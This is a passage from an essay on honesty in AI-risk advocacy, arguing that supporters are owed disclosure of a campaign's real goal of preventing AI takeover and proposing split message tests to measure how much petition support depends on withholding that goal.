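Some supporters might object to a campaigner's religion, but unlike the campaign's real goal, it doesn't help them predict what the campaign will do next. The advocate also can't dismiss a supporter's objection to that goal just because they think the supporter is wrong about AI. Someone who thinks fear of an AI takeover is silly is entitled not to spend their time helping to prevent one.

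Advocacy groups that run message experiments could test how supporters would react to fuller disclosure. They could show half the participants a message about children, and the other half the same message with an added sentence saying that the group's main worry is extinction. If 30% of people who see the original message sign a petition and 28% of those who see the longer one do, disclosure loses few signatures. If only 15% sign after seeing the longer message, about half the signatures from the original depended on people not knowing the group's main worry.
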